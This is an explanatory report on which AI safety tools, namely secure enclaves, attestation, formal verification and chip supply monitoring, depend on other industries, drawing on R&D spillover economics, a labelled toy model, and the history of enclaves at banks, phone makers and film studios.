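# Which AI safety technologies depend on progress in other industries

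## What does it mean for AI safety to depend on another industry?

AI safety is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and to limit the harm when they don't. Part of this work is research on the systems themselves. Another part is testing models before release, protecting them from theft, and checking that companies and governments have kept their promises about them. Auditors, regulators, security teams and perhaps one day treaty inspectors do this second kind of work, and this report calls them safety users. Many of their tools come from industries that developed them for other reasons. Such a tool is called an enabling technology because it makes a safety measure possible, though it does not make an AI system safe by itself. Whether safety users get it in time, and in a form they can use, depends partly on other customers, who may never have thought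 about AI safety.

A 2026 audit illustrates this dependence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmarking organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. They had to stay secret because a model that has trained on the test questions scores too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

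Google also had to protect its model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and adds misuse and national security as reasons to guard the weights. One side therefore had to take a risk. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that previously either the auditor handed over the questions or the company handed over the weights.

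AVERI and Google avoided the choice by using a secure enclave, a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a running program so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. They used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, both of which have enclave features. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure. Each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave against the software it has agreed to. The company then sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the prompts, over encrypted connections. The model answers inside the enclave, which sends out the results and shuts down. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

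The protection had gaps. Google could not remove all the proprietary code from the software that runs the model, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google's services also signed and verified the hardware's report of what it was running. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider and a chipmaker would have to collude to break one. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company being examined, and AVERI had to trust it more than an auditor would want to.

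Still, the test happened, and it was possible because the hardware was already available to rent. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues trace the commercial history in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*: Arm's TrustZone in 2004, Apple's Secure Enclave in the iPhone 5S in 2013, Intel's SGX in 2015, then cloud services from Microsoft and Google between 2017 and 2019. The H100 was the first graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, to support the same idea. The cloud companies were selling confidential computing, the use of enclaves to protect data during processing, to firms that wanted to rent computers without exposing their files to the provider, and AI auditors were hardly the market for any of these products.

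The auditors did need one piece of software that cloud customers had not already paid for. A nonprofit called OpenMined wrote it to let two organisations submit, inspect and approve each other's code. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined credits the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving with a multi-year commitment and thanks Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, among others, for early money. A 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Agreeing on and running that tiny job took 28 minutes, mostly because of the human steps, since computation took only 71 seconds.

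*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* finds the same split for more intrusive audits, where the underlying confidential computing is ready for production but the layer specific to evaluation exists only as a design. Cloud customers paid for most of the underlying technology, and donors interested in safety paid for much of the thin layer on top.

### Four technologies and their safety uses

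**Secure enclaves**, also known as trusted execution environments, can protect model weights from theft, even by someone with access to the machine. They also allow confidential audits like AVERI's. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs, and placed confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance.

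**Attestation** is a signed record, produced by a chip, of which hardware and software it is running. It depends on a root of trust, the key or component whose trustworthiness everything else relies on. Here, that is a secret inside the chip, which the manufacturer vouches for. Attestation lets an auditor confirm what is inside an enclave, and it could let a user confirm that the model answering a question is the one that passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves that runs benchmarks and publishes signed results to a public registry.

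Claims about training are harder to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, so that inspectors could learn what a data centre had really been doing. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, aims at similar goals by mathematics and leans much less on the chipmaker. (Some companies also use the word "attestation" for paperwork about a model's fairness or performance. That is a different thing.)

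**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification. Software called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks each step of the proof. Chip designers and aircraft makers adopted the method early because their mistakes are expensive. Its main attraction for AI safety is that it can rule out the errors attackers exploit in security software, such as the code that controls who can access a model's weights or what an AI agent may do. Gekker and colleagues ranked it ninth, but they disclose a conflict of interest, since one of them co-founded a start-up whose products overlap with that recommendation. A proof also gives no protection against dangers that the specification leaves out.

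**Chip supply monitoring** means tracking AI chips from factory to data centre to learn who holds them and where. It includes location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. The immediate use of monitoring is to enforce export rules, such as the United States' restrictions on selling high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries. A more ambitious use is to verify compliance with a treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. Satellite images and intelligence work can also give a rough picture of another state's computing investments without its cooperation.

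A treaty would need several of these tools together. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Enclaves and attestation help with the first check, but they give no information about undeclared data centres. Finding those requires tracking the chips.

### Inventing, paying and designing

"Depending on another industry" can mean that the industry invented the technology, that it pays for the technology's progress now, or that it decides what the next version will look like. Quite different people can fill these roles for a single technology.

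Lean is the clearest example. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist who has worked at SRI International, Microsoft Research and now Amazon, created it in 2013, when AI labs had little use for such a tool. Funding came later, at first from outside AI labs. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that has led Lean's development since July 2023, lists among its supporters several foundations and Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. In July 2025 Gerko gave $10 million, half to Lean FRO and half to a new initiative for Lean's library of mathematics. The Sloan Foundation, also a funder, said it gave its support because the usual academic structures and incentives suit this kind of engineering badly. The mix of funders began to change in February 2026, when Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, made its first donation. That July, Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest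 single donation in the nonprofit's history.

The nonprofit formally controls Lean's design. But *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) introduces de Moura as both chief architect of Lean FRO and a vice president at Amazon's cloud division, so the largest donor also employs the chief architect. That need not distort anything, and because Lean is open source, unhappy users can copy it and change it. The AI labs are heavy users of Lean. Google DeepMind built its theorem-proving system AlphaProof on it, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

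Chipmakers invented commercial enclaves and still design them, but the money comes from their customers. IDC (2025), a market research firm, surveyed 600 IT leaders in 15 industries and found that 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. IDC names European rules on the digital resilience of financial firms as one driver of adoption. The survey deserves some caution because the headline figure of 75% "already using" the technology consists mostly of pilots, and because the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that exists to speed up adoption, announced the results (Linux Foundation, *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative*, 2025). Still, it is plausible that financial firms are among the buyers. Linux Foundation's *The Challenges and Rewards of Confidential Computing* describes financial institutions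 that pool transaction data inside enclaves to catch money launderers, and AMD's *Confidential Computing* (2026) is a sales paper aimed at the same sector.

Of the three kinds of dependence, invention matters least to a safety user today, because it has already happened. Payment affects how fast a technology improves, but new funders can always join in, as Amazon did with Lean, and a donor can hire more engineers for it. Control of the design is the hardest to get around, because no auditor can alter an Intel processor. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide for organisations securing AI, lists enclave products from AMD, Intel, Arm and IBM and services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A safety user has to choose from roughly these options.

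Security features developed for other industries may not be good enough for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues note that some on-chip security features are already common because they are useful for cybersecurity, but that untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for using them between states. They propose developing open, heavily vetted hardware designs and then getting those designs into the leading AI chips. Researchers and governments could pay for the first step, but the second requires the chipmakers' agreement.

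### AI labs and AI money

These technologies once advanced mostly for reasons unconnected with AI, but that is becoming less true. "The AI industry" covers at least four kinds of company. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. AI chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors. Cloud companies rent out the machines. Business customers, such as banks and hospitals, buy AI as a service or run it on rented hardware. A technology can get very little from the labs and still depend on money from the other three.

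Amazon shows how hard it can be to separate the AI industry from other industries. It is a cloud company that also designs an AI chip called Trainium. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, lists three things Amazon does with the proof assistant: a language for access rules, privacy software, and a compiler that translates AI programs for Trainium. Only the compiler would make no sense in a world without large AI models. Enclaves are also becoming partly an AI product. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models inside enclaves, with an attestation policy that anyone can check, and notes that Anthropic has published its own technical approach. AMD offers banks protection for both customer records and fraud models, and a bank that buys an enclave for its fraud model is arguably both a traditional cloud customer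 and an AI customer.

Progress made outside AI labs may still depend on AI spending, so forecasts need to account for who is paying. If banks' compliance budgets pay for enclaves, progress should continue through a slump in AI spending. If AI customers pay, progress will rise and fall with the AI boom, though the tool for checking AI systems would then grow along with the systems.

Safety users are a small part of the market for these technologies. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day workshop in May 2026 on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems, which covered enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement on confidential evaluations between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards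 and Innovation. These commitments are real but probably too small to change a chipmaker's product plans.

Chip supply monitoring is the hardest row of the table to fill in because it combines satellite images, shipping records, export paperwork and checks on the chips themselves, each with a different owner.

| Technology | Safety use | Original buyers | Main buyers today | Who controls the design |
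|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Protecting model weights; confidential audits | Phone makers, then cloud customers | Banks and other firms with sensitive data; increasingly, firms running AI in the cloud | Chip companies such as Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia; cloud companies for their own versions |
| Attestation | Checking which software or model a machine runs; checking claims about training | Makers and business buyers of PCs and phones | Mostly the buyers of enclaves; blockchain projects for zero-knowledge proofs | Chip companies, which vouch for the keys; open research communities for zero-knowledge proofs |
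| Formal verification | Security software without specified kinds of error | Chip designers and aircraft makers | Chip designers; cloud and software companies such as Amazon and Microsoft; AI mathematics start-ups | Differs by tool; for Lean, a nonprofit whose chief architect works at Amazon |
| Chip supply monitoring | Enforcing export rules; finding undeclared data centres under a treaty | Governments for satellite images and intelligence; freight companies for shipment tracking | Governments and freight companies; chip sellers subject to export rules | Nobody as a whole: satellite operators, logistics firms, governments and chipmakers each control a part |

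## What does spillover economics predict?

An auditor who rents a secure chip benefits from research that banks and cloud customers paid for. Economists call this a spillover. They have studied spillovers since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether private companies do enough research for the economy as a whole. Their theory and measurements also give some grounds for predicting which tools AI safety will get from other industries, how fast those tools will improve, and which tools no company will build.

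The private return on research is what it earns for the firm that pays for it, and the social return is what it earns for everyone, including that firm. A firm compares a project's cost with its private return, so it will turn down some projects whose social return is well above their cost. The result is underinvestment, meaning that spending stops while one more dollar would still return more than a dollar to society.

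### Why firms do too little research

Richard Nelson made the argument for basic science in a 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A scientific discovery may be useful in several industries, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A company can profit from it in the industries where it already operates, and perhaps license it in others, but outsiders will get much of the value. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson recalls that he also thought universities and public laboratories were better places for such work than company laboratories, because they are much more used to making their findings public.

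Three years later, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave three reasons to expect too little research of every kind, especially basic research. First, research is risky, and a company cannot insure itself against a failed project because the insurance would weaken its incentive to make the project succeed. Second, an inventor can keep only part of the value of an invention. Arrow imagines someone who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal withstands great heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the discovery, and so does the next researcher who tries related metals because of it. No workable patent law could make them all pay the discoverer. Third, a discovery costs the same to make whether one factory uses it or a thousand. Once it exists, the best price for society is close to zero, but that would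 not reward the inventor, and any price high enough to do so keeps some users away.

Arrow also concluded that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an inventor who serves a competitive industry. For example, if a monopolist earns 80 a year with its present technology and would earn 100 with a much cheaper one, the invention is worth only 20 a year to it. An outsider who licensed the same improvement to a competitive industry might collect the whole 100. This could matter for AI safety because a handful of companies control the design of secure chips. But those companies have rivals, and Arrow conceded that a monopolist may keep more of the value of its inventions, so his argument is only a weak reason to expect these companies to be complacent.

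### Low prices and borrowed ideas

Economists use "spillover" for two different things, and Griliches (1998) complains in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, a survey first published in 1992, that the literature often confuses them. In the first, an industry buys another industry's products for less than their improved quality is worth. Griliches gives the example of computers, which improved enormously while competition stopped the manufacturers from keeping most of the gain, so the industries that bought many computers benefited. He does not count this as a true knowledge spillover, a term he reserves for ideas that one industry's researchers borrow from another's. The two industries need not trade with each other. Makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments, for example, may buy little from one another and still learn a lot from each other's research.

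AI safety gets both kinds of benefit. When AVERI tested Google's model, it used a rented chip whose security features cost far more to design than an auditor could pay. This benefit comes through low prices, and it lasts only as long as the manufacturer keeps making chips with those features. The published mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs, which blockchain projects now help fund, is a knowledge spillover. It would remain available if every blockchain company closed, but only to people able to use it. Lean falls in between, because users can keep the code they have but would lose future improvements if the donors stopped giving.

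### How large are the spillovers?

The early estimates came from studies of single inventions. Griliches compared the cost of research on hybrid corn with the gains to the public and found that the benefits were about seven times the cost. People misread this as a 700% return, but the return was around 40% a year. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues examined 17 manufacturing innovations, counting unsuccessful competitors' spending and rivals' lost profits. Griliches reports the innovations' median social return as 56%, against a private return of 25%. Researchers tend to pick inventions that worked, which weakens such studies.

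Later economists therefore turned to data on large numbers of firms. This created a different difficulty, because when one company does research, companies working on similar technology can learn from it, but companies selling similar products may lose customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects using data on US firms. It measured closeness in technology by comparing the firms' patents, and closeness in the market by comparing what they sold. The effects could be separated because some firms share technology but not customers, and vice versa.

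The closeness measure runs from 0, when two firms have no patent classes in common, to 1, when their patents fall into the same classes in the same proportions. A firm that patents only in chip design and a firm that splits its patents evenly between chip design and cryptography would score 0.71. For each firm, the researchers added up the accumulated research and development (R&D) of all other firms, weighted by closeness. If the second firm had accumulated $1 billion of R&D, it would add $710 million to the pool the first could learn from. The researchers built a similar pool for market rivals, using sales in place of patents, and estimated how a firm's performance varied with the size of each pool.

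Bloom and his co-authors concluded that the benefits from shared technology outweigh the harm to rivals, and that the social return on R&D is at least twice the private return. They also found lower social returns from smaller firms, which work more in technological niches. (A start-up that makes tools only for AI auditors would be an extreme case of this, since few other companies could use what it learned.)

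Five years later, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms instead of 705 and with data up to 2015. Their calculation is short enough to give in full:

- Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%
- Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The median firm has $2.345 in sales per dollar of accumulated R&D. A firm's output grows by 0.015% when its own R&D stock grows by 1%, and by 0.231% when the R&D of firms close to it in technology grows by 1%. When its market rivals' R&D grows by 1%, its market value falls by 0.086%, and half of that fall is treated as lost output. So about 94% of the social return goes to other firms, and roughly three-quarters of the private return comes from taking customers from rivals.

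The ratio of social to private return is about 4, compared with about 3 in the original sample. The difference comes from re-estimating the returns on a larger sample, in which a firm's own R&D raises its output less, rather than from a change over time. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), by the same team, traced the returns year by year and found both nearly flat. On one measure, the social return went from 64% in 1985 to 61% in 2015 and the private return from 15% to 18%, so if anything the gap narrowed slightly.

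Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The calculation treats all firms as identical in size and connections, although they differ in both. To check for cause and effect, the researchers also ran the analysis using only the differences in R&D that came from tax credits. The apparent effect of shared technology on firms' market value then shrank by two-thirds, perhaps because good news about a technology raises both share prices and research spending. The effect on productivity, which the social return depends on, held up. The effect on market value was also about 48% larger in the decade around the dot-com boom than before it, which Lucking and colleagues attribute to investors' enthusiasm. Estimates of spillovers based on share prices during the AI boom will probably have the same problem.

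### Can there be too much research?

Firms could easily spend too much on research if most of their reward for it comes from taking rivals' customers. Jones and Williams (1997) consider this possibility in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*. A new product may mostly replace an old one, so the inventor collects profits that used to go to somebody else, while society gains only the improvement. Several firms may also pay separately for the same discovery. The theory behind earlier estimates of the social return left out these effects, so one might expect the estimates to be too high.

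Jones and Williams show that, in their model, the estimates are actually a little too low. The errors nearly cancel, and what remains of them points towards more research. They then work out how much more. Society should add research until its return falls to what other investments earn, for which they use 7%, the long-run return on the stock market. A cautious estimate of the return on research is 28%. In their model, the return falls in proportion as research takes a larger share of the economy, so bringing it down from 28% to 7% requires four times the spending. (This four is a multiple of spending and has nothing to do with the ratio of returns in the Lucking study.)

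So the overinvestment argument fails for the economy as a whole, but it may still hold in particular industries. Lucking and colleagues mention that the 2013 study found the strongest rivalry effects in pharmaceuticals, where companies develop near-copies of each other's drugs, and weaker ones in computer hardware. Rivalry might even help chip security. If two chipmakers are competing for banks' business, both may spend more on enclaves than that business alone would justify, and auditors would benefit. But rivalry gives chipmakers no reason to invest in a feature that customers ignore when comparing chips.

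Langlois and Robertson (1996) object more radically, arguing that the whole theory has a thin and misleading picture of productive knowledge. They think a better picture, together with network externalities (the gain to existing users when more people adopt the same thing), tends to reverse the theory's predictions. This may apply to Lean. Each user who adds a theorem to the shared library makes Lean more useful to the others, so people contribute partly because others will benefit, and leakage does not put them off.

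All these estimates concern benefits that pass between firms, so they leave out the benefit to a regulator of being able to check a chip maker's claims. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that studies of this type largely ignore distant and delayed effects. Their paper instead compares the whole country's R&D with the whole country's growth. The United States spends about 2.7% of its income on R&D, and its income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If R&D causes all of that growth, each year's spending buys a permanent 1.8% rise in income. At a 5% discount rate, that rise is worth 36% of a year's income, or $13 for every dollar spent; Jones and Summers say "over $10". Crediting R&D with all growth is generous, since companies also learn by doing and need new equipment before they can use new ideas. Jones and Summers still find high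 returns after allowing for these factors.

There is good evidence that companies do too little research overall. The evidence on the size of the shortfall is much weaker, and none of these studies measured chip security or formal verification, so they don't support using a ratio of 4 in a forecast about secure enclaves.

### Where the research goes

AI safety depends at least as much on what companies research as on how much they research. In his 1959 literature survey, *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson stressed that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention, and that demand and cost explain much of why some technologies advance faster than others.

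The reason is that the cost of designing something is the same however many people buy it. Suppose a security feature costs $50 million to design and adds $10 to what a customer will pay for a chip. A company that sells 5 million chips recovers its money. Now suppose another feature costs the same and is worth $1,000 to each user, but only 10,000 people want it. They would pay $10 million at most, so the company leaves it out, although each of them values it a hundred times as much. (These figures are invented.)

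In Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, innovators choose which technology to improve, and a larger market attracts more of their effort. But scarce goods sell for more, so a small group of buyers with a lot of money can also attract research. This could be important for AI safety if governments became serious buyers of treaty verification technology, since armies and intelligence agencies regularly pay for equipment that nobody else wants.

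Some technologies also need their users to innovate. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these as general-purpose technologies. Many industries use them, they keep improving, and they make it worthwhile for their users to invent things. The computer is the standard example. Better computers give programmers more reason to write software, and useful software gives computer makers more reason to improve their machines. Each side ignores the benefit to the other, so both innovate less than they should, and sometimes each waits for the other.

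An invented example shows how the waiting can last. A chipmaker must spend 4 to add a feature for auditors, and the auditors must spend 4 on software to use it. Each side gains 6 if both invest, for a net gain of 2, but a side that invests alone loses 4, so neither invests. AVERI avoided this problem because the enclaves it needed were already on the market. Where no other customer wants the hardware, there is nobody to break the deadlock. A regulator might hesitate to require a kind of attestation that no chip can provide, and chipmakers see no reason to add it until a regulator requires it.

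Using other firms' research also takes effort. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that research both produces new information and helps a firm understand and use what others have found, an ability they called absorptive capacity. This complicates Arrow's argument because the chance to learn from competitors gives a firm an extra reason to do research, so spillovers may increase research where Arrow would expect them to reduce it. Aghion and Jaravel add in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that a gap between private and social returns can remain.

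Their example is clean energy. If rich countries direct their research towards clean technology and help it to spread, poorer countries may adopt it even without taxes on dirty production. But they must first invest in their ability to adapt the technology to local conditions. In the growth model that Aghion and Jaravel describe, a country raises its productivity by inventing and by closing part of its gap with the leading countries. How much of the gap it closes depends on its investment in imitation, so a country that invests nothing in imitation gains nothing from the leaders' progress, however fast it is.

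Safety users are in a similar position. An institute that has no staff who understand attestation cannot tell a sound report from a worthless one, even if every chip on the market produces such reports. So after a new security feature appears in a product, auditors will probably need more time before they can use it, and how much depends on their own hiring and software.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. A chipmaker spends *c* on features that everyone wants, such as encrypted memory, and *g* on features that only safety users want, such as a record of training runs that a treaty inspector could check. The benefits are:

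- Paying buyers gain 100 ln(1 + *c*).
- Safety users gain 20 ln(1 + *c*) + 10 ln(1 + *g*).

The natural logarithm, ln, is a simple way to describe diminishing returns. Each time 1 + *c* doubles, the paying buyers gain about 69, but each doubling costs twice as much as the one before.

Suppose the chipmaker can charge its buyers for everything they gain and cannot charge safety users at all. Its profit is 100 ln(1 + *c*) − *c* − *g*. An extra dollar spent on *c* brings in 100/(1 + *c*) dollars, so the chipmaker spends until this falls to 1, at *c* = 99. An extra dollar spent on *g* brings in nothing, so *g* = 0.

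Society's gain also includes the safety users' benefits, so it is 120 ln(1 + *c*) + 10 ln(1 + *g*) − *c* − *g*. This is largest when 120/(1 + *c*) = 1 and 10/(1 + *g*) = 1, which gives *c* = 119 and *g* = 9.

| | Features everyone wants | Features only safety users want |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's spending | 99 | 0 |
| Best spending for society | 119 | 9 |
| Share of the best level that the chipmaker supplies | 83% | 0% |
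| Society's return on the next dollar | $1.20 | $10 |
| Society's loss from the shortfall | 1.9 | 14.0 |

The last two rows show that the chipmaker underspends by 20 on shared features and by only 9 on special ones, yet nearly 90% of society's loss comes from the special features. Spending the missing 20 would have produced benefits of 120 ln(120/100), or 21.9, for a net gain of just 1.9. Spending the missing 9 would have produced 10 ln 10, or 23.0, for a net gain of 14.0. Safety users do fairly well out of shared features because someone else has already paid for the valuable early improvements, but nobody has paid for any improvements to special features.

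The 83% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chipmaker could collect only a quarter of what its paying buyers gain, it would spend 24 on shared features, or 20% of the best level. Competition holds prices down, as Griliches's computer makers found, so the true shortfall could be much larger than the table shows. But most of the extra shortfall would hurt banks as much as auditors and has little to do with AI safety.

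The prediction of zero spending on special features is harder to change. Even if safety users could pay something, the chipmaker would have to collect more than a tenth of their benefit to recover its first dollar spent on *g*. Adding a special feature might also lose the chipmaker sales, because paying buyers may not want, for example, a chip that keeps records for inspectors.

On the other hand, the model makes special features look too easy to provide. It lets the chipmaker spend one dollar and get one dollar's worth of feature, but changing a real chip has a large minimum cost. If designing the feature had a fixed cost of more than 14, society would also do best without it. So the absence of a feature that safety users want does not prove that the market has failed.

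The model also leaves out time, rivalry between chipmakers, the expertise that safety users need, and the donors and governments who can pay for *g* directly. It assumes that everyone knows the benefits in advance. In 2006, Nelson thought that neither he nor Arrow had taken uncertainty seriously enough in their early papers, because people often fail even to imagine the path a technology eventually takes. Lean fits his description, since a model like this one written when Lean was created would not have included AI laboratories.

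### Four predictions

With those limits in mind, the theory gives four predictions about technologies that AI safety borrows from other industries.

1. **The pace of progress follows the demand of paying buyers.** A tool should improve quickly when its market is growing and slowly when it isn't, however urgent the need in AI safety. A long run of rapid progress without growing sales, or without some wealthy patron, would count against this.

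2. **Companies supply somewhat too little of the features that everyone wants.** Safety users should find these features usable but later or weaker than would be ideal. This is the hardest prediction to check, because nobody can observe the ideal level, and the worked example shows how easily "somewhat" could become "far".

3. **Companies supply almost none of the features that only safety users want.** Where such features do exist, a donor or a government will usually have paid for them, or another group of customers will turn out to want them after all.

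4. **Support can vanish when buyers' demand shifts.** In the worked example, if the paying buyers lost interest completely, the chipmaker would cut its spending on shared features from 99 to 0, although the safety users' benefits alone would still justify spending 19. Safety users would probably get little warning, since the decision would turn on sales figures in a market they don't belong to. They would keep whatever knowledge the industry had published, but they could no longer count on new hardware or on repairs to the old.

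## How do secure enclaves work, and who has paid for them?

Secure enclaves are a good first test of these predictions because their main buyers have changed several times. Banks, phone makers, film studios and cloud customers each wanted something slightly different from them, and AI companies now buy them too.

### How an enclave keeps its secrets

A computer does its calculations on a processor but keeps most of its data on separate memory chips. On a cloud machine, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among several customers, and it can normally read all their memory. An administrator who controls the hypervisor, or a thief who has taken over the administrator's account, can read it too.

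An enclave blocks this because the processor stops other software from using the protected program's memory and encrypts whatever the program sends to the memory chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that on current cloud processors each protected machine has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine inside the processor uses to encrypt data on the way out and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor still allocates the program's memory, but it can read only encrypted data there. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the hypervisor can also still see which addresses the program uses, and that can give an attacker clues.

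According to Trask and colleagues, the chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and no software, including the cloud provider's, can read it. The chip signs attestation reports with a second, permanent secret that the manufacturer burns into it.

Data is harder to protect on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU has its own memory and can only calculate with unencrypted data, and whoever runs the machine can tap the link between the GPU and the main processor. Nvidia has published few details of its solution, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together from patents, open-source code and intercepted messages between the software and the chip. When the machine starts, software inside the enclave establishes a shared secret with a small security processor on the GPU, and both derive keys from it. To send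 data, the enclave encrypts it and leaves it in a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and processes it behind a firewall that blocks outside access. Results return the same way.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its memory. The firewall protects that memory, and the memory chips are hard to tap because they sit in the same sealed package as the GPU. The GPU also needs an enclave on the main processor to set up the connection.

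A company can use this arrangement to run its model on somebody else's machine. It delivers the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the signed reports have been verified. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists some things this does not prevent, such as bugs in the protected program or an operator switching the machine off.

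### One program or a whole machine

Intel's SGX protects a single program. Programmers originally had to split each application into a protected part and an unprotected part, and every switch between the two takes time. Protected memory was at first limited to 128 megabytes. Even a small language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes in a common format, more than a hundred times as much.

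AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Customers can move existing software into these confidential virtual machines without rewriting it, but they have to trust more code. An auditor of an SGX enclave mostly checks one program and a thin layer beneath it. With a confidential virtual machine, the auditor also has to consider the operating system, drivers and background services.

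Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the same Llama 2 language models under SGX and TDX. Intel provided some funding and hardware. On one processor, SGX slowed the models by 4.8–6.2% and TDX by 5.5–10.7%. Part of TDX's slowdown came from virtualization rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine was already 1.8–5.4% slower than running directly on the hardware. On two processors, TDX's slowdown rose to 12–24%, partly because the processors have to encrypt the traffic between them.

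SGX was slightly faster and left less code to inspect, but the researchers found TDX considerably easier to use for complex work. Cloud customers care a lot about ease of use, and AMD, Intel and the big cloud companies have all moved towards protecting whole virtual machines. This has mostly helped safety users too, because AI software is large and awkward to rewrite, though it also gives them more code to inspect.

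### Banks, phones and films

The basic idea is much older than SGX. Unmitigated Risk, a blog by a security practitioner, traces it to the smart cards of the late 1960s, tiny computers in tamper-resistant packages. By the 1980s, banks, telephone companies and governments were using such cards for cryptography. IBM's 4758, on sale by the late 1990s, was a larger version for servers. It ran customers' own code inside an enclosure that erased its keys if somebody opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures.

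Phone makers came next. In 2013, Apple put a separate security processor in the iPhone 5S to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and later used it to protect payments too. Customers paid for the processor when they bought a phone they could unlock with a finger, whether or not they knew it was there.

When Intel introduced SGX in 2015, its main purpose was copy protection, including for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Film studios wanted people to be able to watch a film on a PC without being able to copy it, so the enclave had to keep secrets from the machine's owner. An auditor who tests a model on the developer's own computers similarly needs to keep secrets from the developer. But a thief who broke into an enclave holding the weights of a leading AI model would gain something worth far more than a film.

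Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021. Unmitigated Risk attributes this to a lack of demand from copy protection, but that is one practitioner's opinion. Researchers had been publishing attacks on SGX since 2017, so Intel may have had other reasons. SGX survived on server chips, where it had cloud customers, and the machines Chrapek and colleagues tested use a later generation of Intel's server chips.

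The episode fits the prediction that support can vanish when buyers' demand shifts. A safety tool built around enclaves in ordinary PCs would have lost its hardware support on new machines because of a decision that had nothing to do with safety, while the same tool built for servers would have kept its hardware support. Whether safety users can rely on a technology therefore depends partly on which other customers buy the same product.

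Unlike film studios, cloud customers such as banks and hospitals wanted to keep their records from the cloud company and from other customers on the same machine. AMD designed SEV, the forerunner of SEV-SNP, for virtual machines and released it in 2016. Buyers included financial firms that analysed data jointly, health researchers, and companies subject to rules about who may handle their data. Unmitigated Risk describes these as real markets but not mass markets.

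These customers also changed the design. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between AI and cryptography, observes that enclave products have moved towards very low overhead, even though this makes them less resistant to physical attack. That trade-off probably made sense for a bank that trusts a large cloud company's physical security. A treaty inspector, whose opponent may own the building where the hardware is kept, would rather have something closer to the 4758. New buyers can therefore make a technology less useful to some of its users, even if they improve it for most.

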